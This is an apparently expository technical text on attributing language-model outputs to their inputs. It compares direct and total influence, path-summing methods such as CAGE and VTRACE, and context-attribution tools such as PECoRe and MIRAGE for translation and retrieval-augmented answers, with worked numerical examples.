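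Gradients, attention weights, LRP and ALTI+ require the model's weights, or at least a system that exposes the model's internal calculations. A compressed version of the model may be enough, since Sarti and colleagues found only minimal differences in a small manual check of GPT-2 with 8-bit weights.

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and probabilistic attribution need only the log-probabilities of a supplied text. Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to get when the model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's API. A service that returns log-probabilities only for text it has just generated isn't enough, because these methods must score the same original response after each change to the input.

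If a service returns only text, an analyst can still estimate the probability of a response by generating many responses and counting exact matches. The five words of *De leraar verliest zijn baan* have a combined probability of about 1.3%, so 500 attempts would produce about six copies. The method works only for short responses, because a full paragraph would probably never appear twice.

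## Does the source get credit for its influence through earlier output?

The methods described so far attribute one token at a time and hold the target prefix fixed, so they measure only the source's direct influence on each prediction. If the source also determined the prefix, the scores for later tokens leave out that indirect influence.

Suppose a model answers a question from a supplied document, and its answer names "Paris" twice. An analyst deletes the document, forces the model to give the same answer, and compares the probabilities with those from the original run.

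| | With the document | Without it | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "Paris" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| Second "Paris" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The second mention of Paris barely changes because the first is still in the prefix, and the model can repeat it. Without the document, the model would probably have named another city the first time and then repeated that one, so the 0.02 likely understates how much the second mention depends on the document.

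Total influence includes this effect. Suppose that after naming another city first, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02 in the second place, with or without the document. If the model writes the answer itself, the probability of "Paris" in the second place is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02 ≈ 0.86 with the document and 0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.07 without it. Removing the document now lowers the log-probability by about 2.6.

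Direct influence includes the source information that the vectors at prefix positions carry, but not the source's effect on which tokens are in the prefix.

### Long reasoning widens the gap

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer's target prefix can be thousands of tokens long. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B find several items scattered through a long text. The model was right both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers then used AttnLRP to attribute the final answer.

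The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. Pan and colleagues also measured the share of key input tokens that were among the 10% of input tokens with the highest scores. That share fell from 26% for direct answers to below 10% with reasoning.

That ranking excluded the model's own tokens, so the second result isn't just a consequence of the first. The order of the input tokens also got worse, which rescaling their scores wouldn't fix. This is probably because the reasoning had already copied out the facts, so the answer took little from the original sentences.

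### Adding up the paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that tries to recover the missing influence from the stepwise scores. An ordinary attribution method first scores every earlier token for each output token. CAGE keeps the scores among output tokens, which most existing methods for attributing an output to its prompt discard.

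It sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total. If $T_{ij}$ is the original score of token $j$ for output token $i$, the new score is:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Take two prompt tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and three output tokens with these direct scores:

| Output token | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
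| $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| $g_3$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The token $g_1$ has only the prompt before it, so its total influence is the same as its direct influence, (0.8, 0.2). For $g_2$, CAGE replaces the 0.6 on $g_1$ with 0.6 times the prompt scores of $g_1$. This gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 for $p_1$ and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 for $p_2$. For $g_3$ the totals are:

$$p_1: \; 0 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.58 = 0.566$$

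$$p_2: \; 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.42 = 0.434$$

With the paths through earlier output included, $p_1$ has more influence on $g_3$ than $p_2$ does. An analyst who looked only at the direct scores, 0 for $p_1$ and 0.1 for $p_2$, would conclude that $p_1$ had no influence.

CAGE computes all the totals at once:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $A$ has one row and one column for every token, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The entries of $A^2$ cover paths with one token in between, those of $A^3$ cover paths with two, and so on. The series ends because a token can influence only later tokens.

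Walker and Ewetz also give a sum for a single output token, but read literally, it counts only paths with at most one intermediate token. In the example, it gives prompt scores of 0.23 and 0.35 for $g_3$, which add up to 0.58. The missing 0.42 comes from the path from $g_3$ through $g_2$ and $g_1$ to the prompt. The closed form includes this path and is consistent with their statement that the prompt scores add up to one.

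The same calculation works on the scores from "The teacher loses her job". In the *zijn* column, the direct score of "teacher" is 0.04 after scaling the listed scores to add up to one. Adding the paths through the Dutch words raises it to 0.14, and the largest addition comes through *leraar*. "Teacher" had little direct influence on the wrong pronoun, but it influenced the noun that the pronoun matches. The scores are unsigned, so they still don't show that "teacher" pushed the model towards *zijn*.

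### What happens to the source share?

In CAGE, the total influence of the prompt is always one. Every path starts at a prompt token, because only the prompt precedes the first output token. A model that ignored its source and always wrote the same Dutch sentence would therefore get the same total as one that translated faithfully.

So a total source share can't measure how much the model relied on the source when the source is the only other input. If the prompt has several parts, the analyst can still divide the total among them. It is also useful to compare the direct part with the rest. In the example, 0.1 of the influence on $g_3$ is direct and 0.9 passes through earlier output.

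### Does adding the paths improve the scores?

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with sums of direct scores on four models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They used five base methods:

- deleting a sentence and measuring the drop in log-probability
- context length probing, which here deletes sentences in the same way but measures the change in the whole next-token distribution
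- ReAGent, which replaces text with another model's guesses
- integrated gradients
- attention weights multiplied by integrated gradients

All the scores were for whole sentences. In the Facts dataset, the model had to list some of the statements in the prompt. Math contained word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and MorehopQA contained questions that require several reasoning steps.

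In a Facts example, the model listed the second, third and fifth statements from its prompt, and the researchers computed attributions for the last two. Both approaches identified the third and fifth statements in the prompt as sources. CAGE also gave a score to the second, which Walker and Ewetz interpret as the model keeping track of what it had already listed. That may be right, but CAGE would pass any score on the first listed statement back to its original in the prompt, whatever the reason for the score.

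CAGE's best-known result, an average improvement of 40% and a maximum of 134%, is for Math only. It is measured by attribution coverage, the fraction of needed sentences whose share of the total is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

The improvement varied widely between the base methods. Averaged over the four models, it was about 90% for deletion and 84% for ReAGent, but only 15% for context length probing, 7% for attention times integrated gradients and 4% for integrated gradients. Even after this improvement, coverage with deletion was only about 0.43.

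Coverage also has a weakness, because it can be perfect even when the scores don't distinguish needed sentences from irrelevant ones. Suppose a problem has three needed sentences and two irrelevant ones, and the accepted range for a needed sentence is 0.17 to 0.50. Scoring all five sentences 0.20 would give perfect coverage. CAGE averages rows of scores, which tends to even them out, so some of the improvement could come from smoothing.

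Deletion tests don't have this problem. They remove the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measure how fast the original output becomes less likely. CAGE scored better in all 120 of these comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. The evidence that adding the paths helps is quite consistent, but the typical gain is much smaller than 40%.

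### Objections to summing paths

#### Influence may not be linear

CAGE multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the products, as if each step passed on a fixed fraction of the influence. But in a real model, two output tokens might each be enough to determine the next one, or might matter only together. Walker and Ewetz reply that CAGE is a structured abstraction and isn't meant to reproduce the model's internal computation. They also point out that attention rollout, integrated gradients and other common methods rely on similar simplifications.

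This is a reasonable defence of using the method, but it doesn't show that the approximation is good. Unlike in a single attribution, the errors can also compound, because a path through ten output tokens multiplies eleven estimated scores.

#### Negative evidence disappears

Suppose the document says that the company left Lyon for Paris. If "Lyon" makes "Paris" less likely, CAGE gives "Lyon" a direct score of zero. CAGE also misses some positive influence. A source sentence might make a wrong intermediate result less likely, and that result might make the correct answer less likely. The sentence then indirectly supports the correct answer, but CAGE discards both negative effects.

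Walker and Ewetz respond that negative scores make the sums unstable, with signs that keep flipping and influences that cancel out. They also cite layer-wise relevance propagation as an earlier method that suppresses negative signals to get clearer results.

Their own test of these choices, on 100 MorehopQA inputs for each of two models, gave less clear results than they suggest. The deletion-test scores for Qwen 3 8B are below (lower is better).

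| Base method | Direct scores only | CAGE | CAGE without row scaling | CAGE with raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deletion | 0.241–0.246 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Walker and Ewetz conclude that relaxing either rule consistently makes the results worse. But for attention times integrated gradients, leaving out the row scaling gave a slightly better score. These differences are small compared with the variation between inputs, so the choice probably matters little for that method.

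With sentence deletion, scaling the rows clearly helped, but removing negative scores hardly did (0.212 against 0.214). The experiments didn't include a version that kept the signs and scaled each row by its absolute values. The results therefore support scaling more strongly than removing negative scores.

#### A path is not an intervention

The score from a prompt token to an output token measures the prompt token's influence on that output token within the existing text. It doesn't show what the model would have written if the prompt token had been different, or whether that other text would have made any difference.

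For example, a style instruction might lead a model to write "twelve" instead of "12", and a later step might multiply that number by three. The instruction influenced the choice of "twelve", and "twelve" influenced the answer. CAGE would multiply the scores for these two influences and credit the instruction for the answer, although "12" would have led to the same answer.

Walker and Ewetz largely concede this point when they describe CAGE as an abstraction, but they go too far when they repeatedly describe it as capturing causal influence. An analyst can use a path sum to choose which parts of the source to change, but still has to change them and have the model generate the output again to test their causal influence.

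### Following fewer paths or all of them

Pan and colleagues note that CAGE works at the level of sentences and takes a lot of computation. Their method, FlashTrace, uses the same distance-based scores as ALTI but scores a span of output tokens at once. It adds up the vectors in the span and compares each input's combined contribution with that sum. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds for a 5,000-token span, while the fastest earlier method they tested took over 38 minutes.

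FlashTrace first attributes the answer to the input and the reasoning tokens. It then attributes the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the score it received in the first step. If the first step assigns 0.1 to the input and 0.9 to the reasoning, and the second assigns 0.3 of its total to the input, the input gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The other 0.63 stays on the reasoning tokens, and further steps could trace more of it to the input.

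Pan and colleagues used only one such extra step in most of their experiments. On MorehopQA, a version that traced every reasoning token separately had a better deletion score (0.116 versus 0.128) but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. They describe the two as matching, though the faster method's score was about 10% worse.

Stopping early can matter more when influence is spread over many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that takes in an image and reasons in text. The image is part of the source, and the model processes it as a grid of patches. In a picture of a police officer, the cap mattered for the answer, and its influence passed through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the relevant patch 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised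 it to 2nd.

VTRACE uses almost the same closed form as CAGE but adds a factor that controls the weight of longer paths. It also scales the whole matrix by its largest entry instead of scaling each row, so the totals for the source don't have to add up to one.

Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, leaving out the indirect paths worsened the deletion score for images and text together from 0.187 to 0.273, while leaving out either of the method's other two components worsened it only to 0.200. This is stronger evidence for indirect paths than a single photograph provides, although the test keeps the model's original response fixed.

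One of those other components measures the split between image and text. Yuan and colleagues mask the image, then the text, then both, and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the drops are 2, 5 and 9, masking both lowers it by 2 more than the sum of the separate drops. They divide the extra 2 equally, which gives the image 3 and the text 6, so the image's share is one third. The same calculation could compare a document with an instruction.

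### Scoring the reasoning along with the answer

Whole-response attribution can also credit the source for earlier output without adding up paths. In the "Paris" example, the drop for the whole answer is at least 2.89 + 0.02 = 2.91, because the first mention is part of what the analyst is explaining. The analyst can do the same with reasoning by treating the reasoning and the answer as one target.

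*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach and keeps negative evidence. It runs the model once with the original source and once with all source tokens masked, forcing the same response both times. It then divides the difference in log-probability among the source tokens, working backwards through the model.

DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs because ordinary gradients can't divide a large change exactly. If an operation squares its input and the input changes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts a rise of 12, while the average slope is 4, which gives exactly 8. The token scores can therefore be positive or negative and still add up to the measured difference.

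On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which required the model to look up several keys at once. DeltaTrace's strong results are unsurprising because these tests delete parts of the prompt and score the whole original response, the same quantity that DeltaTrace divides. Pan and colleagues also include the reasoning in the response they score. Neither set of tests directly measures total influence on the final answer.

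The distinction matters because a model can reason about part of the source without using it in the answer. According to *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, only a small fraction of long reasoning contributes meaningfully to the answer. If a model writes 500 tokens about a paragraph of the source and then abandons the idea, whole-response attribution would still give that paragraph a high score.

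The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers score them. On one task, where the model follows a chain of variable assignments, Pan and colleagues reported that FlashTrace found 70% of the relevant tokens and AttnLRP 21%. When Liang and colleagues attributed the answer and counted only tokens in the body of the passage, FlashTrace found 72% and AttnLRP 83%. The choice of protocol seems to matter more here than the choice of method.

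### Letting the model continue afresh

A researcher can measure total influence without path sums by changing part of the text and letting the model write the rest again. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for sentences in a model's reasoning. The study used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It included one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences each.

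For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write a different one. They then compared the distributions of final answers. A replacement that means the same as the original reveals little about the original's influence, so their main measure counts only continuations whose new sentence was sufficiently different in meaning.

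An older approach interrupts the model before and after a sentence and forces an immediate answer. With forced answers, sentences that carry out calculations seemed most important. With fresh continuations, planning sentences and expressions of doubt mattered more. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but if the plan already determined it, the model will usually produce it again in a fresh continuation.

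One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. As the model pursued its first idea, the expected accuracy of its continuations fell steadily. The thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal, raised the expected accuracy sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately didn't reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

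Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct influence by blocking all later attention to a sentence and recording how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The two sets of results were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It was 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart, which have less room for indirect effects.

They consider these correlations substantial, given that the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 means direct influence poorly predicts which sentences have the most total influence. Blocking attention also creates conditions that did not occur in the model's training, which may explain some of the disagreement.

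The same procedure can measure the total influence of the source. The analyst removes a sentence from the document, generates 100 new answers and counts how many still name Paris. If the same fact appears elsewhere in the document, the count may not change, so resampling has the same problem with redundant information as leave-one-out. Resampling also takes a lot of computation, and with 100 answers, an estimate near 50% still has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is enough to hide small effects.

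#### Testing a path sum with fresh continuations

Path sums and regeneration can also be combined. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a graph from a model's attention weights and kept only the influence that could reach the answer. They then blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had Qwen3-4B-Base regenerate its solutions to school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset.

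| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

This supports path sums better than a test with a fixed response, because the model was free to reach the same answer another way. But the high-flow tokens were often punctuation, line breaks, variables and mathematical operators. Blocking these might do more damage than blocking ordinary words even if the paths didn't matter, and comparing them with randomly selected tokens doesn't control for that. The method also starts with equal flow from every token of the question, so it is better evidence about the reasoning than about which parts of the source mattered.

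### Choosing between direct and total influence

Direct influence measures what the model uses to predict a token, given the text it already has. It is the right way to find out whether the model used the document again when it generated the second "Paris" or just repeated the first.

Total influence shows whether the output would have been different if the source had been different. An analyst needs this measure to find out whether the document is the reason the answer names Paris at all, and has to change the document and let the model write a new answer. A path sum such as CAGE can trace the existing answer back to likely parts of the document, which helps the analyst choose what to change first.

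## How are words traced to surrounding sentences in the source and the target?

When a model translates a document, it may need information from outside the current sentence. In a film dialogue, one speaker asks "How's the boat?" and another answers, "Not as fast as it used to be." As *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (2023) explains, "it" becomes *il* or *elle* in French depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. That noun, the antecedent, may be in an earlier sentence, as "boat" is here.

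Source and target therefore have two layers each:

| Side | Earlier sentences (context) | Current sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "How's the boat?" | "Not as fast as it used to be." |
| Target | *Comment va le bateau ?* | The French words so far |

The English context shows that "it" refers to a boat, but doesn't determine the gender of the French pronoun. After *le bateau*, the pronoun has to be *il*. If the earlier French sentence had used *la barque*, a word for a small boat, the pronoun would have to be *elle*. Sometimes the source context is enough, as when an English "she" shows that "my friend" is a woman.

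The target context is part of the target prefix, so a plain source share counts *bateau* as target-side even though the model produced it because of "boat" in the source.

### Which words did the context change?

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) presents PECoRe, a method that finds the output words that depend on context and then the context words they depend on. In its English-to-Italian example, the model produces *alla pastorella* ("to the shepherdess") and the pronoun *le* ("them", for a feminine noun). The cue for *pastorella* is "she" in the English context, while the cue for *le* is *le pecore* ("the sheep") in the Italian context, because *pecore* is feminine and English "sheep" has no grammatical gender.

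To find words like *le*, PECoRe has the model translate the sentence with its context. It then forces the same translation through the model with the context removed on both sides, and compares the two sets of probabilities at each token. Suppose they look like this just before *le*:

| Next word | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| *le* (feminine) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *li* (masculine) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
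| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two of the measures that Sarti and colleagues tested use only the word in the translation. The likelihood ratio divides its probability with context by the sum of its two probabilities, which gives 0.8. P-CXMI is based on the log of 0.8 / 0.2, about 1.39. KL divergence uses every row of the table:

$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.7} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.91$$

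KL divergence can detect changes that the other two miss. If *le* had a probability of 0.5 in both runs, those two would show no effect, even if the context had moved most of the remaining probability from one alternative to another.

The fourth measure, relative context saliency, is the share of gradient attribution that falls on context tokens. It is the closest of the four to a source share.

PECoRe flags tokens that score at least one standard deviation above the sentence's average. This threshold is relative, so it can flag a token even when the context hardly matters. With scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, PECoRe would flag the fourth token.

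### Which context words were responsible?

The second step uses contrastive attribution, which needs an alternative word (the foil) for each flagged token. The translation without context can't always supply one, because its word order may differ. In one example, the model produces *Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?* ("Are they at the hotel?", feminine) with context and *Ils sont à l'hôtel ?* without it. PECoRe therefore makes the model start with *Sont-* without context and uses its next word, *ils*, as the foil for *elles*.

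For a context token $c$, the score is then the length of a gradient:

$$a_c = \big\lVert \nabla_c \big( P_{\text{ctx}}(\textit{elles}) - P_{\text{no-ctx}}(\textit{ils}) \big) \big\rVert$$

Read literally, this contrast has no effect on the gradient with respect to a context token, because the second probability comes from a run that doesn't include the context. Sarti and colleagues also tested the gradient of the KL divergence, which avoids the problem because the probabilities without context still affect how much weight each possible next word gets.

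Both steps hold the earlier words of the translation fixed, so PECoRe measures direct influence. In one test, a model translated "goods" as *biens*, a masculine noun that it had already used in the previous sentence. Without context it wrote *marchandises*, which is feminine. The participle for "taxed" changed too, from *taxées* to *taxés*, but PECoRe didn't flag it because, once *biens* was in the translation, the participle no longer depended directly on the earlier sentences.

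### Tests on English-French translation

Sarti and colleagues tested three encoder-decoder models: two sizes of OpusMT and the multilingual mBART-50. They fine-tuned the models on 242,000 examples from TED talks, with zero to four preceding sentences as context, and then on 11,000 examples with ambiguous pronouns. The examples without context matter for the first step, since a model always trained with context might behave oddly when it was missing.

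The test data needed human labels for both the context-dependent words and their cues. SCAT+ has 250 film-dialogue examples with pronouns. The researchers selected them from a larger set that had some wrong automatic labels, such as one that marked the "it" inside "hit" as a pronoun. DiscEval-MT has 400 handwritten examples. Half test pronouns and half test word choice, such as whether "bow" means a weapon or a ribbon.

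The larger OpusMT model gave these results:

| Test set | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 41% | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, word choice | 31% | 38% | 10% |

The last two columns differ by the words that the model also got right without context, often by defaulting to the masculine or the most common meaning. On SCAT+, these words made up 25 of the 83 percentage points, so a correct pronoun is weak evidence that a model used the context.

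#### Agreement with the annotators

In the first step, the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI agreed well with the annotators on translations that were correct only with context, but less well on the full test sets. KL divergence did as well or better. Relative context saliency did poorly, so a large attribution share on the context doesn't mean that the context changed the word.

Some of PECoRe's apparent errors came from gaps in the SCAT+ labels. It flagged French words for "you" and "your" because their formality matched the earlier sentences, but the annotators had labelled only gendered pronouns.

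Sarti and colleagues ran the second step first from the correct context-dependent words, then from the words that KL divergence had flagged. The two gradient methods found the annotators' cues most reliably across the datasets, though results varied a lot between examples. The researchers also tried the average attention weight and the single attention head that agreed best with the annotators on each dataset. That head's performance fell the most when the starting words came from the first step, and an analyst couldn't select it without already having the annotators' labels.

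Errors in flagging words carry over to the cues, because a missed pronoun gets no cues and a wrongly flagged word adds cues that no annotator marked. The resulting drop in plausibility was larger on the two pronoun sets than on word choice. Sarti and colleagues conclude that tests that start from the correct words may overestimate plausibility on data similar to a model's training data.

Cues were also easier to find in models that received only source context. But models that received both source and target context generally translated better, so easier attribution isn't a good reason to leave out the target context.

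#### Mistakes that came from the context

The researchers then applied PECoRe to unlabeled Wikipedia text. One passage described how a mob of market women forced the King and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. In the next sentence, "they" refers to the royal pair, so French needs the masculine *ils*. The model wrote *ils* without context but *elles* with it, and PECoRe traced *elles* to the market women. In another passage, the model changed the rugby score "26-00" to "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence gave a time as 10:00.

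Mistakes in the target context can also spread. mBART-50 translated "reindeer" as *renards* ("foxes") in one sentence and repeated *renards* in the next, although it translated the word correctly as *rennes* without context.

### Why agreement with annotators isn't enough

The agreement scores measure how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility), not how accurately it reflects what the model did (faithfulness). Sarti and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "A report about the Impressionists has won the writing competition." An annotator asked why the verb is "has" and not "have" would point to "report", but a model might rely on "A", which also signals a singular noun. A faithful method would then highlight "A" and get a low agreement score.

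The reverse can happen too. A grammar program that found every antecedent would agree with the annotators perfectly without ever running the translation model.

Low agreement can also mean either that the model used the wrong word or that the method misidentified the word the model used. In the example of the King, PECoRe's attribution is useful because no annotator would choose the market women as the antecedent.

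PECoRe's first step gives firmer evidence about the model because it removes the context and measures the change, but it removes all the context at once. The claim that the mention of the market women caused *elles* is based on gradients, and deleting or replacing that mention would test it more directly.

### How much attribution does the antecedent get?

In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) used ALTI+ to measure the share of attribution that went to known antecedents. They trained small encoder-decoders to translate from English into German and French with up to five earlier sentences on each side. One model received everything joined into a single sequence. Another had separate encoders for the source context, the current source sentence and the target context. A third was trained only on single sentences and then given context.

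They forced the model to produce the correct translations in ContraPro, a dataset of ambiguous pronouns. The German results are below. Accuracy is how often the model scored the correct pronoun higher than a wrong one.

| Model | Antecedent | All context | Current sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sequence | 2.86% | 78.09% | 21.91% | 58% |
| Trained on single sentences | 1.69% | 89.71% | 10.29% | 47% |
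| Separate encoders | 0.07% | 2.36% | 97.64% | 43% |

The model with the highest context share could hardly translate when given context. On TED talks, its BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation, out of 100) fell from 23.2 on single sentences to 3.5 with context. A high context share can therefore mean that the model cannot handle the context.

The 78% share that the single-sequence model gives to context is also less impressive than it looks, because five earlier sentences on each side contain far more words than the current sentence. An equal score for every word would give the context a similar or higher share. Sentences in the German dataset average eight or nine tokens, so an equal split would give an antecedent and its translation very roughly 2% together. The measured 2.86% is only a little higher. The clearest result in the table is the separate encoders' 0.07%, which is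 far below an equal split.

A test that replaced the context with random tokens supports that result. The model with separate encoders had a BLEU score of 23.7 with correct, random or no context. The single-sequence model scored 23.3 with correct context and 20.2 with random tokens, which Mohammed and Niculae interpret as a sign that it used the correct context. But it scored 23.4 with no context, so the test shows that random tokens harmed the translations, not that the correct context improved them. The pronoun test gives better evidence of a benefit, since context raised the single-sequence model's accuracy from 45% to 58%.

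The researchers located the antecedents automatically and checked the French results against human annotations. The model with separate encoders gave antecedents the smallest share with both sets of labels. The single-sequence model's share was about ten times as large with automatic labels (2.59% against 0.25%), but only about twice as large with human ones (1.03% against 0.53%). Automatic labels seem good enough to identify the weakest model here, but not to measure how far it trails.

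### Large language models and document context

In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) extended this work to nine decoder-only models. They measured the antecedent's share in five of these models with ALTI-Logit, which traces a word's logit back to the input, and with input erasure, which works like leave-one-out.

Under both methods, the antecedent got its lowest shares in EuroLLM-9B-Inst and TowerInstruct 7B, the two best translators of the five. TowerInstruct gave the context as a whole the highest share. Mohammed and Niculae conclude that translation models need training that directs them to the relevant parts of the context. But they also report no striking differences between the models, so the ranking deserves limited weight.

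Their other experiment suggests a different conclusion about EuroLLM. They replaced each antecedent with a word of a different gender and counted how often the models still produced the original pronoun. A model that did not use the antecedent should have produced that pronoun about as often as before.

| Model | German, original → replaced | Drop | French, original → replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
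| EuroLLM-9B-Inst | 29.6 → 21.8 | 7.8 | 36.7 → 25.4 | 11.3 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 30.7 → 27.1 | 3.6 | 39.5 → 29.3 | 10.2 |
| ALMA 7B | 30.6 → 25.6 | 5.0 | 29.7 → 22.7 | 7.0 |
| TowerBase 7B | 28.9 → 25.1 | 3.8 | 36.3 → 26.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.1 → 22.1 | 4.0 | 34.0 → 24.8 | 9.2 |

EuroLLM had the largest drop of the five models in both languages, despite its low antecedent share. The comparison isn't exact, because the attribution test used two earlier sentence pairs and a sample of 2,000 examples, while this one used five pairs. An out-of-place noun might also disrupt a translation for reasons unrelated to gender. Still, a small share doesn't prove that a word had little effect on the pronoun, because one word among many can have a low percentage and still decide between two pronouns.

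The nine language models are still not good at pronouns. The small encoder-decoder that the researchers trained for comparison wrote the correct German pronoun 56.2% of the time with context, well above all nine, although most of them translated TED talks better. These are fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### Tracing answers to retrieved documents

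The same two steps work when the context is a set of documents and the output is an answer. Inseq offers PECoRe as the *attribute-context* command, which Sarti and colleagues used for the Hawaiian islands example.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) turns the method into a citation tool called MIRAGE. MIRAGE flags answer tokens whose predictions change when the documents are missing, finds the document tokens with the highest contrastive gradients, and cites the documents that contain them. Each answer sentence gets the citations of all its flagged tokens. It needs two forward passes plus one backward pass per flagged token.

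MIRAGE computes the probabilities of the chosen word and the foil from the same input, with the documents included, so the contrast affects the scores. But the formula as written gives only zero scores if the model would choose the same word without the documents, because the two probabilities are then identical. This happens even if the documents made the word much more likely.

#### Agreement with human citations

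Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu by comparing it with human judgements of whether a document supported an answer. They kept only the 1,144 test examples where the model, a multilingual encoder-decoder, reproduced the annotated answer on its own. Forcing it to produce the other answers would have meant explaining text that it wouldn't naturally write.

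MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after the researchers used 142 labelled examples to set its threshold. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to check whether one text supports another scored 68.0% on the original languages and 84.2% after machine translation into English. MIRAGE therefore roughly matched a much larger model without translation.

The second test used long English answers from two decoder-only models. It compared MIRAGE's citations with those the models wrote when prompted, using the support checker to evaluate both. Precision is the percentage of citations that the checker accepted, and recall is the percentage of sentences whose citations supported them.

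| Model | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Model's own citations | 41.4 | 24.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Model's own citations | 37.9 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 |

Much of the gain in recall probably comes from how rarely these models cited anything. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and Llama 2 left 62.4%. Neither model was trained to cite, so the results are weak evidence about models that were.

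#### Support and influence can disagree

The human annotators and the support checker judged support, while MIRAGE estimates influence, so high agreement shows plausibility, as it does for PECoRe.

Zephyr generated an answer stating that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. A retrieved document said only that the code can stop an alarm that has already gone off. Zephyr cited that document for the claim, and the support checker also identified it as support, while MIRAGE produced no citation. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim.

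A document can influence a sentence that misstates it, and a faithful method should then cite the document. The missing citation is correct only if the document had little effect on what Zephyr wrote. MIRAGE's threshold also depends on the other scores in the answer, so a sentence that the document moderately affected can go without a citation when other words have much higher scores. Deleting the document and having Zephyr answer again would help show whether the keypad came from it.

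## What has the split shown about translation and hallucination?

A translation model relies less on the source as it generates more of the translation. Voita and colleagues found this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a prediction's score among the input tokens. They trained Transformer-base, a standard encoder-decoder, on random samples of 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs from the WMT14 English-French dataset. The results for individual output positions come from the model trained on 1 million pairs and are averaged over sentence pairs of fixed length. Other lengths gave the same patterns.

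The source share fell as the translation progressed and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer prefix reduces uncertainty about which source words to use next, but gives the model more text to continue fluently.

Part of the decline in the source's share occurs because the prefix grows with each output token. If every token had the same score, a 20-token source would have a share of 95% at the second output token and 48% at the twenty-third. The drop at the final marker is better evidence of a real change, because the prefix has only one more token than at the step before, which would lower the source's share by about one percentage point if all scores were equal.

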